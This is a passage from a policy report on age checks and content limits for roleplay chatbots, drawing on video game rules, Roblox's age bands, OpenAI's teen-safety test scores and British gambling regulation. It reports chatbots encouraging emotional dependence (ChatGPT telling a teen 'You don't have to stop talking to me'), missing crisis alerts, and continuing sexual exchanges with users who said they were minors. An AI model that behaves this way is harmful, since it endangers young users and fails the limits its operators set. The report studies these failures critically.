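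The comparison between stores is stronger evidence. Of 306 apps available on both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple, and only four were the other way round. Character.AI, rated Teen on Google Play, was one of the 106. The rating systems differ, so some disagreement is legitimate, but a parent can't easily tell which rating to believe.

Wrong ratings matter more as app stores begin to enforce ratings. In Britain, the European Economic Area, Australia and a few other countries, Google blocks users it has determined to be minors from getting apps rated 18+. That could keep a teenager away from hundreds of small roleplay apps without each app having to check ages. But the block doesn't apply to an explicit chatbot whose developer has obtained a Teen rating.

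### China's limits on playtime

China limits minors' playtime within the games. Players must register with their real names and national identity numbers, which lets companies apply different limits to adults and minors. Rules issued in November 2019 allowed under-18s 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, which comes to three hours in a normal week.

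In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues tested whether China's 2019 playtime rules reduced heavy play. Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, supplied data on more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion Chinese accounts. The researchers found no credible fall in heavy play. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week after the rules as before, an increase the researchers had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter. A further analysis of the 2021 rules didn't change their conclusion.

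The data did not identify minors, which is a serious limitation. If minors were a tenth of heavy players and the rules stopped half of them, heavy play would fall by only 5% overall, and a 6% rise among adults would hide the change. The study is good evidence that the rules did not greatly reduce heavy play across these games, but the rules could still have had a large effect on children.

Figures from Tencent, China's largest games company, suggest that the 2021 rules reduced minors' playtime. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. In 2022 an industry association reported that more than three-quarters of young players played for no more than three hours a week. Both Tencent and the association had reason to please the government. Tencent's figure also covers only players it recognized as minors,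 so it would exclude a child who had switched to a grandparent's account.

Account borrowing was common enough that Tencent acted against it. In 2021 it began asking for face scans when some adult accounts were used for a long time at night, and it took legal action against services that rented or sold accounts. China had already linked accounts to state identity records, which is stricter than almost anything proposed for chatbots elsewhere, but companies still had to check who was playing.

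### South Korea's night-time ban

From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. The law largely exempted phone games, which became much more popular in the following years. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) found no practically significant reduction in the targeted teenagers' internet use.

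The law also led one company to exclude all minors. In 2021 Microsoft moved *Minecraft*, a building game popular with children, to an account system that only adults could use in South Korea, because the company had not built a way to block only under-16s at night. The resulting protests added to pressure for repeal, and the night-time ban ended in January 2022. South Korea kept a system that lets parents and children request limits on playing hours. If a country requires a special chatbot version for minors, a foreign company may likewise exclude them instead of building one.

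### Roblox's age bands

Roblox, a platform where users build games and play them together, now sorts people into six age bands rather than just separating adults from minors. It announced in November 2025 that anyone who wanted to chat would have to pass a face scan or show an identity document, and it extended the requirement worldwide in January 2026. The bands are under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 or over. Users can generally chat with people in their own band and the ones next to it, and children under 9 need a parent's permission.

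Facial age estimation is often off by two or three years for young people, and the age bands are narrow compared with that error. A 12-year-old estimated to be 13 moves up a band and can chat with 17-year-olds. A challenge age can't solve this, because raising the threshold for one band pushes more people into the band below.

Within days of the worldwide launch of Roblox's age checks, Wired reported that the system had grouped some children with adults and some adults with children. Roblox acknowledged that some parents had taken the check for their children, who were then classed as 21 or over. Sellers also offered age-checked accounts on eBay for a few dollars. Roblox said that 45% of its daily users had completed a check by the end of January, so its figures did not yet show how the rest would respond.

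Roblox can correct some age-check mistakes by comparing a user's behavior with their recorded age and asking for another check. Better Internet for Kids reports that Roblox is also adopting the IARC rating system, so PEGI ratings will appear on individual games. In 2023, IARC refused to put a loot-box label on Roblox as a whole because users made so much of its content. Parents should learn more from separate ratings for each game, but those ratings won't cover what players write to each other.

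A roleplay chatbot would avoid one danger of Roblox's system, which is that an adult mistaken for a 14-year-old can talk to children. On a chatbot, that adult would only get the restricted version.

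## Can a chatbot be kept within an age rating?

If the service has a restricted version, minors whom the age check correctly identifies get that version. It protects them only if the model stays within its limits in every conversation. The adult version also has limits, because some material is unlawful or dangerous whatever the user's age.

### How operators build a restricted version

An operator doesn't need a separate model for teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, consists of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

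In the simplest layer, the app sends the model hidden instructions along with the conversation. These can specify that the user is a minor and what the model should avoid. Under OpenAI's written rules for under-18s, the model should not suggest that it has feelings for the user, imply that it has a body, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if nothing in the scene is graphic. This ban on roleplay is easier to apply than a ban on explicit scenes, because the model only has to recognize the type of scene, not judge how explicit it can be. But it also seems to exclude a sword fight with a goblin, which many children's games include.

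Developers can also train the model to behave differently when an account is marked as a minor's, by giving it examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. OpenAI used additional safety training of this kind for its August models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that for the model released in September, the company made the under-18 rules part of post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds. Training makes a bad reply less likely, but the model can still write one.

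A classifier is a separate program that scores messages for content such as sexual material. The app can run it on both the user's messages and the model's replies, and block anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A low threshold may block a biology question or the kiss in a school play, but raising it lets more unsuitable text through.

A roleplay service can also limit which characters minors may use, but on Character.AI that would have excluded most characters. Kieserman and colleagues classed 63% of the 1,468 most popular characters they studied as intimate and 5% as clearly not. The other 32% were unclear, though the researchers suspect that creators meant some of those for romance too. In a random sample of 1,000 characters, 51% were intimate, 6% were not and 43% were unclear. If the service let minors use the unclear ones, it would have to rely on the other layers to keep those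 conversations innocent.

Several layers catch more bad replies than one does. If three layers each missed one bad reply in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, more would probably get through, because a scene that is hard for one program to judge is usually hard for the others.

### Why long roleplay is harder to control

The hidden instructions may be only a few hundred words long, while after a few evenings of roleplay the model's input may also include tens of thousands of words of story. The model produces plausible continuations, so the longer a character has been jealous or flirtatious, the more likely the model is to keep writing the character that way. Each reply may go only slightly further than the one before, so there may be no obvious point at which the story broke the rules.

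A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so apps have to shorten very long chat histories. If an app drops the earliest messages or replaces them with a summary, it may lose the user's mention of being 14.

Classifiers often have too little context. "She locked the door" could come from a burglary, a romance or an abduction, and a program that reads one message at a time can't tell which. The operator can give it more of the conversation, but this takes more computing and can delay the reply. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty in its tests on self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can. It now has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

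Fiction also makes it harder to decide what the rule should be. A murder mystery has to include a murder, and a character who threatens the user may be the villain the user asked for.

Adults disagree about where to draw these lines even in the same chats. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology to review excerpts from Character.AI conversations that users aged 13 to 21 had donated. Parents tended to rate a chat as high-risk because of a single event, such as a flirtatious line or a mention of suicide. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. A filter that satisfied the parents would interrupt many harmless stories, and one that satisfied the experts might have to track a user's chats for weeks.

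Participants suggested ratings like those for films and games, with a card for each character that disclosed its age, values and likely behavior. The card would help parents, but it could only predict how the character would behave. The researchers used excerpts because some of the full chats took 40 minutes to read, so a rating body would struggle to check many of them.

Even a low failure rate adds up over a long chat. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking a limit, independently of the others. A teenager then has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure in 200 replies, and a 63% chance in 1,000. Real failures are more likely to cluster in certain conversations, so fewer teenagers would see any, but those who did would see several.

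### OpenAI's tests of its teen limits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. It contains the company's first dedicated tests of its teen rules. OpenAI took difficult examples from real ChatGPT use and graded the models' replies against those rules. A score of 0.97 means 97% of the replies were acceptable. Sol is the larger of the two August models and Luna the smaller.

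| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |

OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so these scores don't measure how often its models fail in everyday use. They may also understate how well teenagers are protected, because the company generally tests its models without ChatGPT's surrounding filters. But its standard tests grade only the final reply in a fixed conversation, so they can't show whether the model would have kept to the same limit for another 200 replies.

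Sexual content is among the best-controlled categories. Emotional reliance, the category that matters most for a companion chatbot, did not improve between June and August.

The next small model apparently did worse on sexual content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published on October 7, again covers users under 18. The news site Implicator reported that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.904 on sexual content for this group, against 0.984 for its predecessor. If those scores are right, the share of hard cases with unacceptable replies rose from 1.6% to 9.6%.

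That comparison is fair only if both models were tested on the same version of the test, and OpenAI warns that its data and graders change over time. The difference may also be partly due to chance. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between its August models and the GPT-5.5 versions on the teen tests, although the eating-disorder score rose by 17 points. Either the tests contain few conversations or OpenAI's statement doesn't apply to every category.

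Still, a newer model can evidently be worse at staying within a teen limit. In September, the larger GPT-6 Astra had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teen categories. Operators replace their models every few months, sometimes every few weeks, and a rating based on tests of the old model doesn't carry over to the new one.

### Outside tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. This is the best outside evidence that a restricted version can keep to a limit on sexual content, but the limit is unusually simple because OpenAI bars teenagers from all romantic roleplay.

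The institute nonetheless rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, mainly because of how it handled teenagers in distress. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written on the institute's behalf, reports that when clinical reviewers had judged that a prompt called for a crisis resource, the share of ChatGPT's responses naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. ChatGPT also recommended a particular kind of health professional less often (58% of responses, down from 68%), although it more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

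The teen version may not have caused that decline, because the two rounds of tests may have used different models. The institute ran its first round in July and early August, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models on August 6. In OpenAI's own simulated conversations about self-harm, which were not specific to teenagers, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the June model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Which change was responsible matters to an operator trying to fix the problem, even if it makes no difference to a parent.

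Alerts to parents also failed. On newly linked accounts, testers posing as teenagers discussed self-harm for up to an hour, and one wrote about making a plan to end their life, but no alert reached the parent's account. The testers received four alerts in total, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a new account, but Fowler reports failures well after that. A system that waits for a pattern is closer to what Yu's experts wanted than to what the parents wanted. But the experts also favored alerting someone in a crisis, and a stated plan for suicide is clearly a crisis.

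ChatGPT also still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that friends had complained about the time spent chatting with it, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Its answers in the test conversations about friendship were no better overall after the launch than before.

Some test accounts never reached the teen version. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, with references to puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged it in a reply, but OpenAI did not move the accounts. A separate model estimates age, and it can miss something that the model writing the replies takes into account. The test doesn't yield an error rate, because scripted accounts may look different from a real child's in other ways, such as their hours of activity. It does show that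 even telling ChatGPT outright that you are 13 may not be enough to get an account moved to the teen version.

The institute has argued for keeping teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer. It takes money from philanthropy and the AI industry, including makers of products it tests, but says it keeps full editorial control. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a journalist's test from launch week that covered only homework. ChatGPT first refused to write a fictional 15-year-old's essay, then agreed after a little pushback. A limit on homework is presumably a lower priority than one on sex, but in this small example the rule lasted for only one reply.

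None of these tests covered a dedicated roleplay app, where characters are meant to flirt, threaten and sulk. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which companion chatbots continued sexualized exchanges after users disclosed that they were minors. A restricted version of such an app would probably be harder to control than ChatGPT, because the model would have to play an emotional character while avoiding much of what makes that character appealing.

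### What the adult version must still refuse

An adult version that permits erotica must still refuse sexual content involving minors. In one respect, running it is harder than running a teen version, even though it has fewer things to forbid.

If a chatbot refuses all sexual scenes, it doesn't matter much if the model fails to notice that a character is 16. Once the operator permits such scenes, the model must correctly judge the characters' ages and whether they consent. These facts may have come up hours earlier in the story or only by implication, and a permitted scene can use almost the same words as a forbidden one.

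This probably helps explain why OpenAI's models, once trained on sexual material for the planned adult mode, also wrote scenes that the company meant to forbid. Training on such material makes a wide range of related text more likely, and sexual writing online includes much that OpenAI wanted to keep out.

Even without an adult mode, ChatGPT's models make mistakes with sexual content. OpenAI tested them without its outer filters on hard cases involving sexual content and minors. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.991 after its May update and 0.939 after its June update, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.922 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.966. Sol also did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content in general, and OpenAI relies on an additional filter to keep graphic erotica from users. An operator that sold erotica couldn't use that filter and would need one that distinguished between kinds of explicit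 scene.

In Kieserman and colleagues' data on the roleplay service Character.AI, about 5% of popular characters and 4% of a random sample had a stated age of 13 to 17. Kieserman and colleagues report higher figures, 21% and 28%, because they include only characters whose descriptions state an age. Those were 344 of the 1,468 popular characters and 157 of the 1,000 in the random sample.

If that English-only sample is typical of the 5.76 million characters the team collected, about 250,000 of them had a stated age in that range. The true number of young characters is probably higher, because a description can identify a character as a high-school student without giving an age. The count includes characters in innocent stories, and teenagers, whom Character.AI still admitted at the time, presumably wrote many of them. But the researchers also found scenarios that romantically paired a minor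 with an adult, such as a student with a teacher.

When the service becomes adults-only, a 15-year-old character written by a 15-year-old stays in the library, where every user is supposed to be an adult. The operator could remove all characters with a stated age under 18, but this would also remove many harmless school stories. It would also miss characters with no stated age and users who play a minor themselves. A safer rule would keep characters under 18 out of any mode that permits sexual scenes and have the model treat an unclear age as under 18. The model would then refuse some adults' 25-year-old characters, which seems an acceptable drawback.

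A chatbot also cannot always detect that a character is based on a real person. One of the most used characters in the study was based on a real K-pop singer, who appeared as the user's boss in a scene with romantic overtones. A model can recognize a famous name, but it cannot identify a character called Emily as the user's colleague unless the user says so.

In roleplay involving suicide, the model has to detect when the user is in real danger. A character may grieve or talk about death without harming the user. One Reddit user described rehearsing situations that had set off past mental health episodes and called this an important part of recovery. Ending every dark scene would prevent this kind of rehearsal. But a model that stays in character when the user is in danger could encourage suicide, and OpenAI's falling score on simulated self-harm conversations shows that an update can make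 a model's responses worse. The company did not see the same decline in trials with actual users and is investigating the difference.

Operators can also intervene with the user instead of controlling the chatbot's reply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behavior and direct people to help. Requiring verified adult accounts could make repeat offenders easier to exclude, because they couldn't sign up again with just another email address.

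### Whole-service or content gate?

British experience with services open to all ages is discouraging. Ofcom asked children whether they recalled seeing harmful content on such services. Before the new child-protection duties, 70% did, and afterward 73% did. The difference is too small to show that things got worse, but a large improvement should have been visible. The question didn't measure how much harmful content children saw or how severe it was, and the services were not roleplay chatbots.

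A content gate can fail if minors pass the age check or if the restricted version shows content it should exclude. Suppose 1,000 minors try to use a service whose check passes 5% of them as adults, and 10% of those in the restricted version eventually see such content. Fifty minors reach the adult version and 95 of the other 950 see excluded content in the restricted one, so 145 are exposed in total. If the same check controlled access to the whole service, only the 50 who passed it would be exposed.

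However, the whole-service gate also turns away 950 minors. If more than 95 of them move to an ungated chatbot, more minors are exposed than under the content gate. The whole-service gate could lose its advantage even if fewer move, because one bad reply in a restricted version is usually less harmful than months on a service with no limits. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the share who would move. A restricted version that teenagers like therefore offers some protection even if it occasionally fails.

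For a dedicated roleplay service, an age check on the whole service is still the better choice. Most of its characters are romantic or could easily become so, and a teen version that excluded them would keep few users away from rivals that don't check ages. If the teen version kept them, the operator would be relying on the model to stay within its limits in long, emotional conversations, where it does so least reliably.

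A general assistant has to use a content gate, since teenagers need the assistant for schoolwork and questions they can't ask at home. The operator should check age before any romantic or sexual roleplay begins. If it waits until a scene becomes explicit, a minor will already have read everything that led up to it.

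## What does gambling show about protecting adults after they are let in?

Rules for pornography and video games mostly stop protecting people once they have shown they are old enough. Gambling law goes further, because gambling stays risky for some adults. Most customers lose a little money and come to no harm, while a minority lose more than they can afford. High-spending customers are few but supply a significant proportion of the industry's revenue, according to *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026), written for Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission. Permissive roleplay chatbots probably resemble gambling more than films. Adults may lawfully use them, most seem to do so safely, and the people at risk are likely to be among the heaviest users.

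### Britain's rules for online gambling

Operators need a license from the Gambling Commission to offer online gambling in Britain. The Commission's *Customer identity verification* condition requires them to verify at least a customer's name, address and date of birth before letting the customer gamble. The Commission also requires them to verify age before the customer deposits money or tries a free version of a gambling game. These rules took effect on May 7, 2019. Operators previously had 72 hours to check a new customer's age, according to the Commission's *Proposed changes to social responsibility code provision 3.2.11*, so a 15-year-old might have gambled for three days before being checked.

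Operators compare the details a customer types in with records that other organizations hold, but some have done this carelessly. Rhodes and Webster (2026) report in *Reminder of identity verification requirements for remote operators* that operators had accepted initials, nicknames and business addresses, even for some of their highest-spending customers.

Since October 31, 2025, operators have also had to show customers a box for typing in a financial limit, at registration or at the first deposit, as Bird & Bird's *Gambling Commission consultation response* explains. A further rule standardizes deposit limits so that they count everything paid in, without subtracting winnings. The Commission postponed this rule from June 30 to September 30, 2026, according to AlienWP's *UK Gambling Commission extends deposit limit deadline to September 2026*.

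Once a customer is playing, the operator must watch for signs of harm. The Gambling Commission lists seven kinds, including spending, time spent gambling, use of tools such as limits, and what customers tell the operator. Since October 2023, the Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) has required automated processes that act promptly on strong signs. An employee must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision. Compliance is uneven. In one enforcement case, the Commission found that an operator's only automatic controls for preventing harm as it happened were financial.

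Two financial checks add to this monitoring. The lighter one is a search of public records for signs of financial trouble, such as bankruptcy. It has applied since February 28, 2025, to customers whose net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) exceed £150 in 30 days, according to Wiggin. The heavier one, the financial risk assessment, uses credit records to identify customers with defaults, serious arrears or a debt management plan. The Commission decided in July 2026 to introduce it in stages. The table shows the net deposits above which an operator will have to carry out this assessment.

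| Stage and period | Customers 25 or over | Customers under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, 24 hours | £5,000 | £2,500 |
| Final stage, 24 hours | £1,000 | £750 |
| Final stage, 90 days | £3,000 | £2,000 |

The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) justifies the assessments with credit data on high-spending customers. These customers were two to four times as likely as other consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the previous year. In a pilot, credit agencies could assess 97% of the accounts above the thresholds without asking the customer for documents. Fewer than 3% of all accounts would need an assessment even in the final stage.

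An assessment doesn't automatically stop anyone from gambling. The operator may respond by sending the customer less marketing or helping them set a deposit limit. During the early stages, the Commission won't punish an operator for failing to act on the result, although the operator's other duties still apply. The assessments have not begun. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November the Commission said it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

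The law also limits the product. An adult may stake at most £5 on each spin of an online slot game, or £2 if aged 18 to 24. These limits took effect on April 9 and May 21, 2025, respectively, according to CMS's *Gambling Law Reform Tracker*. Online slots previously had no legal stake limit, unlike slot machines in shops and arcades. The government's *Government response to consultation* cites strong evidence that online slots are risky in themselves and argues that unlimited stakes probably made them worse. The lower limit for young adults followed research showing that gambling harm was rising in that age group, according to *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots*.

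A stake limit slows losses but doesn't cap them. Suppose a player spins every five seconds on a game that keeps 5% of stakes on average. At £5 a spin, that player stakes £3,600 an hour and loses about £180. At £2 a spin, the average loss is £72 an hour. The player can also switch to online roulette or blackjack, which the Gambling Commission confirms are outside the limits.

The remaining protection is GAMSTOP, a national self-exclusion register. Someone who wants to stop gambling online signs up once, for between six months and five years, and every licensed online operator must then refuse them. Operators find these people by comparing customers' details with the register, so a mistake in the identity check can also make the exclusion fail. Rhodes and Webster describe operators that had registered customers under a middle name instead of a first name, so their records no longer matched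 GAMSTOP's. A self-excluded person could get back in this way without trying to deceive anyone.

### What minors still gamble on

For the Commission's annual survey of young people, 3,867 pupils aged 11 to 17 in England, Scotland and Wales completed a questionnaire in class between January and June 2026. Mullan (2026), in *Fewer British Teenagers Are Gambling With Their Own Money, UKGC Survey Finds*, reports that 26% had spent their own money on gambling in the previous year, compared with 31% in 2022. The 2022 sample left out independent schools and one of the older year groups, so the fall is only approximate.

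Most of this gambling was legal for children. Among pupils, 19% had played arcade machines such as penny pushers and claw grabs, and 11% had bet with friends or family. Only 5% had spent money on age-restricted gambling. The survey also found that 22% had spent their own money on video game loot boxes, which British law does not treat as gambling.

Three percent of pupils had bet on a betting site or app, 3% had played on a casino site, and 7% had gambled online in some form. Among those who had used betting or casino sites, played online bingo or bet on esports, 29% had used a parent's account with permission and 8% had done so without it. If that group is about 7% of the sample, roughly 80 pupils, or 2% of those surveyed, had used a parent's account with permission. The identity check doesn't prevent this. The published figures don't show how many of the others had used unlicensed sites.

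Three percent of the sample is about 116 pupils, so a few dozen joke, careless or boastful answers could greatly distort these percentages. *Fact or fantasy?* (Bjoerck, 2026), a report in a trade publication, says that industry analysts consider some of the survey's numbers unbelievable. The industry has an interest in low figures, but some of the survey's answers are inconsistent. Of the pupils who had seen gambling advertisements, 10% said that one had prompted them to spend money, yet some of these pupils reported elsewhere that they hadn't gambled.

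By contrast, Public Health Wales' *More than one in five year 11 boys in Wales report gambling* (2026) found a significant rise in the share of boys aged 15 and 16 who had spent their own money on gambling in the previous seven days. But the question was about gambling in general, so the answers can't show whether the boys got past an online age check.

Underage use of licensed gambling sites therefore appears to be uncommon in Britain, and much of what remains seems to involve an adult's account. It is uncertain how much the 2019 rule contributed to this, because the survey's current series begins three years later. Parents can also detect a borrowed gambling account more easily than a borrowed chatbot subscription, because a teenager's gambling losses leave a record on the parent's bank statement, while chatbot use adds no extra charge.

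### Limits that customers choose for themselves

Few people use a spending limit if they have to look for it. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) cites earlier research in which 1.2% of 47,134 customers on one betting website had set one. The 2019 trial tested whether asking people to set a limit would help.

The trial took place on the website of a publicly governed gambling operator in Åland, an autonomous region of Finland. The website randomly assigned each new customer to one of four groups. It asked three groups to set a deposit limit, each at a different moment, and left customers in the fourth to find the limit-setting tool on their own. The researchers followed 4,328 customers in Finland who mainly played slots for 90 days after they registered.

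| When the website asked | Set a limit | Of those, later raised or removed it | Of those, reached it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| At registration | 45.0% | 31% | 47% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29% | 53% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39% | 61% |
| Never | 6.5% | 41% | 74% |

The prompts greatly increased the number of people who set limits but did not detectably reduce losses. Customers in the prompted groups were as likely to lose money as the others, and any difference in the amounts lost could be due to chance. More than a quarter of customers never came back after their first day, so many had few losses to prevent. But the result was the same among the most active tenth, whose typical losses were about 20 times as high.

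The design of the limit probably explains much of this. Customers could set the limit at any amount, and when they reached it, the website showed them a link to change it. An increase took effect after seven days. In the meantime, customers could presumably deposit money with another operator, which the study would not have recorded.

The trial also shows how easily an operator could mislead people about such tools. In the group asked at registration, customers who set a limit and kept to it lost less than those who set none. This doesn't prove that limits work, because people who keep to a limit may be careful with money anyway. In the group that never saw a prompt, customers who set a limit lost more than those who didn't, perhaps because they looked for the tool when they were already in trouble. Only the comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids both problems, and it showed no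 benefit.

After registering their plan, Ivanova and colleagues changed their main measure of losses and decided to focus on slot players. Such changes are more worrying when a study reports a success. A small benefit remains possible, but the trial gives little reason to expect much from Britain's new box at registration, where customers answer a similar question.

### Limits that customers can't remove

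A binding limit can also fail if it is too high. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records for about 47,000 customers of bwin, a betting company that set a maximum deposit. Only 160 of them, or 0.3%, ever exceeded the maximum. They placed more and larger bets than other customers, and their gambling became slightly worse afterward. The limit did not evidently help them, although the study had no similar group without a limit for comparison.

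In the summer of 2020, Sweden imposed a temporary legal cap on weekly deposits for online casino gambling because it feared that the pandemic would make gambling problems worse. *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* (Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg, 2022) surveyed 619 online gamblers, more than half of whom were moderate-risk or problem gamblers who had reached the cap. Of the 372 people who knew that the cap had limited them, 39% believed it had reduced their gambling. Only 23% of the full sample thought it was a bad measure, so even heavy gamblers may tolerate a binding limit fairly well.

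This survey is weaker evidence than the Finnish trial because it relied on people's own impressions, it had no comparison group, and the state-owned operator that sent it out also employed some of the researchers. Still, its 39% result is more encouraging than the Finnish one, and it concerns many people who were already in difficulty.

A loss limit at one operator is less effective if the customer can open an account with another. Norway largely avoids this problem in its legal market because a state company, Norsk Tipping, has a monopoly on most online gambling and can apply one loss limit across its games. Britain has many competing operators, so a similar limit would require them to share data on each customer's losses.

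Self-exclusion through GAMSTOP is voluntary, but someone who signs up can't change their mind later that day. This addresses the weakness of the limits in the Finnish trial, which let people undo a calm decision while they still wanted to gamble. The benefit of self-exclusion is hard to measure because people tend to sign up when things are at their worst, and some would have cut down anyway. The register also doesn't help people who don't yet think they have a problem.

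### Do strict rules push players to unlicensed sites?

The industry mainly objects that customers who dislike checks and limits will move to unlicensed operators, which offer none of these protections. Its reaction to the financial risk assessments was hostile, as the title of Evans (2026), *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’*, suggests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (2026), argues that the pilot left important problems unresolved and questions whether the scheme is proportionate.

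The objection is plausible, since users of pornography sites moved in this way. It applies most strongly to the people the rules are meant to protect. A self-excluded gambler who relapses can't lawfully get an account with any licensed online operator, so an unlicensed site is the obvious place to go.

Rhodes replies that the effect depends on how operators respond to a bad result, and that a proportionate response is less likely to drive customers away. She points out that many operators already ask heavy spenders for bank statements or similar documents, and that the industry blames these requests for sending people to illegal sites. An automatic credit check could therefore reduce the problem. Her argument is fair for customers who pass the check, but weaker for customers in debt, who may face new restrictions because of it.

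Unlicensed operators don't report their revenue to the Commission, so any estimate of their market has to rely on indirect evidence such as surveys and web traffic. It also matters who produces the estimate, because licensed operators benefit from a high one, which makes stricter rules look dangerous. The Commission has some financial interest too. *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees* explains that its income comes mostly from license fees based on operators' revenue, so it would lose money if many customers left the licensed market.

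Licensed operators' online casino revenue rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026, according to Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*. The slot limits applied for almost all of that year, so they did not cause a mass departure from licensed sites. But unlicensed sites could have grown at the same time, and the heaviest players could have left while others spent more. The increase also gives reason to doubt that the limits greatly reduced gambling, let alone harm.

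### What makes these rules enforceable?

British gambling regulation depends on licenses, traceable money, a measurable loss and a shared register. Permissive roleplay chatbots lack most of this.

The Commission can attach a new condition to every gambling license at once, as the government did with the slot limits, and can fine an operator or take its license away. A roleplay company in Britain needs no license to open, so a regulator has to discover each service, establish that the law covers it, and pursue it separately.

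Gamblers are identifiable because they have to deposit money and want to collect any winnings, which gives them a reason to provide their real name and bank details. Banks can see the payments and block them at the customer's request, and the charity worker Heffron argues that banks can help reduce gambling harm further. Chatbot subscriptions create similar payment records, but many people use free versions, and people who run a model on their own computer don't pay anyone to use it.

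The main harm in gambling can also be measured in pounds. An operator can calculate exactly how much a customer has deposited in 90 days, and a regulator can set a threshold. Deposits capture only part of the harm, so the Commission also requires operators to monitor time and behavior. A chatbot operator can count hours or messages, but it's much less clear how those relate to harm. One adult may spend four hours a day on a fantasy story without ill effect, while another is in danger after 20 minutes. Spending doesn't distinguish them either if both pay the same monthly subscription. The chatbot operator does have one kind of evidence that a casino usually lacks, because users sometimes write that they are lonely, can't stop or want to die.

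The register works because every licensed operator knows its customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, whereas a chatbot company may know only an email address. An age check that proves only that a user is over 18 protects privacy well, but it can't show that the user has asked to be excluded, or that they are 19 and should have a lower limit. Without another shared identifier, each company could exclude only its own users, who could immediately open an account with a competitor.

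Parliament could create a license and a shared register for chatbots, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. It would be much harder to provide a measure of harm as clear as a gambler's losses, because researchers have not yet found one for chatbots.

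## Which harms to verified adults remain, and what could reduce them?

Researchers have no measure of chatbot harm as simple as a gambler's losses, so they rely mostly on questionnaires about loneliness, dependence and well-being. The results suggest that a few minutes of conversation a day does most adults little good or harm. The findings about heavy users are more worrying, but they come mainly from people who chose to use chatbots heavily, so it's hard to tell what the chatbots caused.

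### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology, which made nine conditions.

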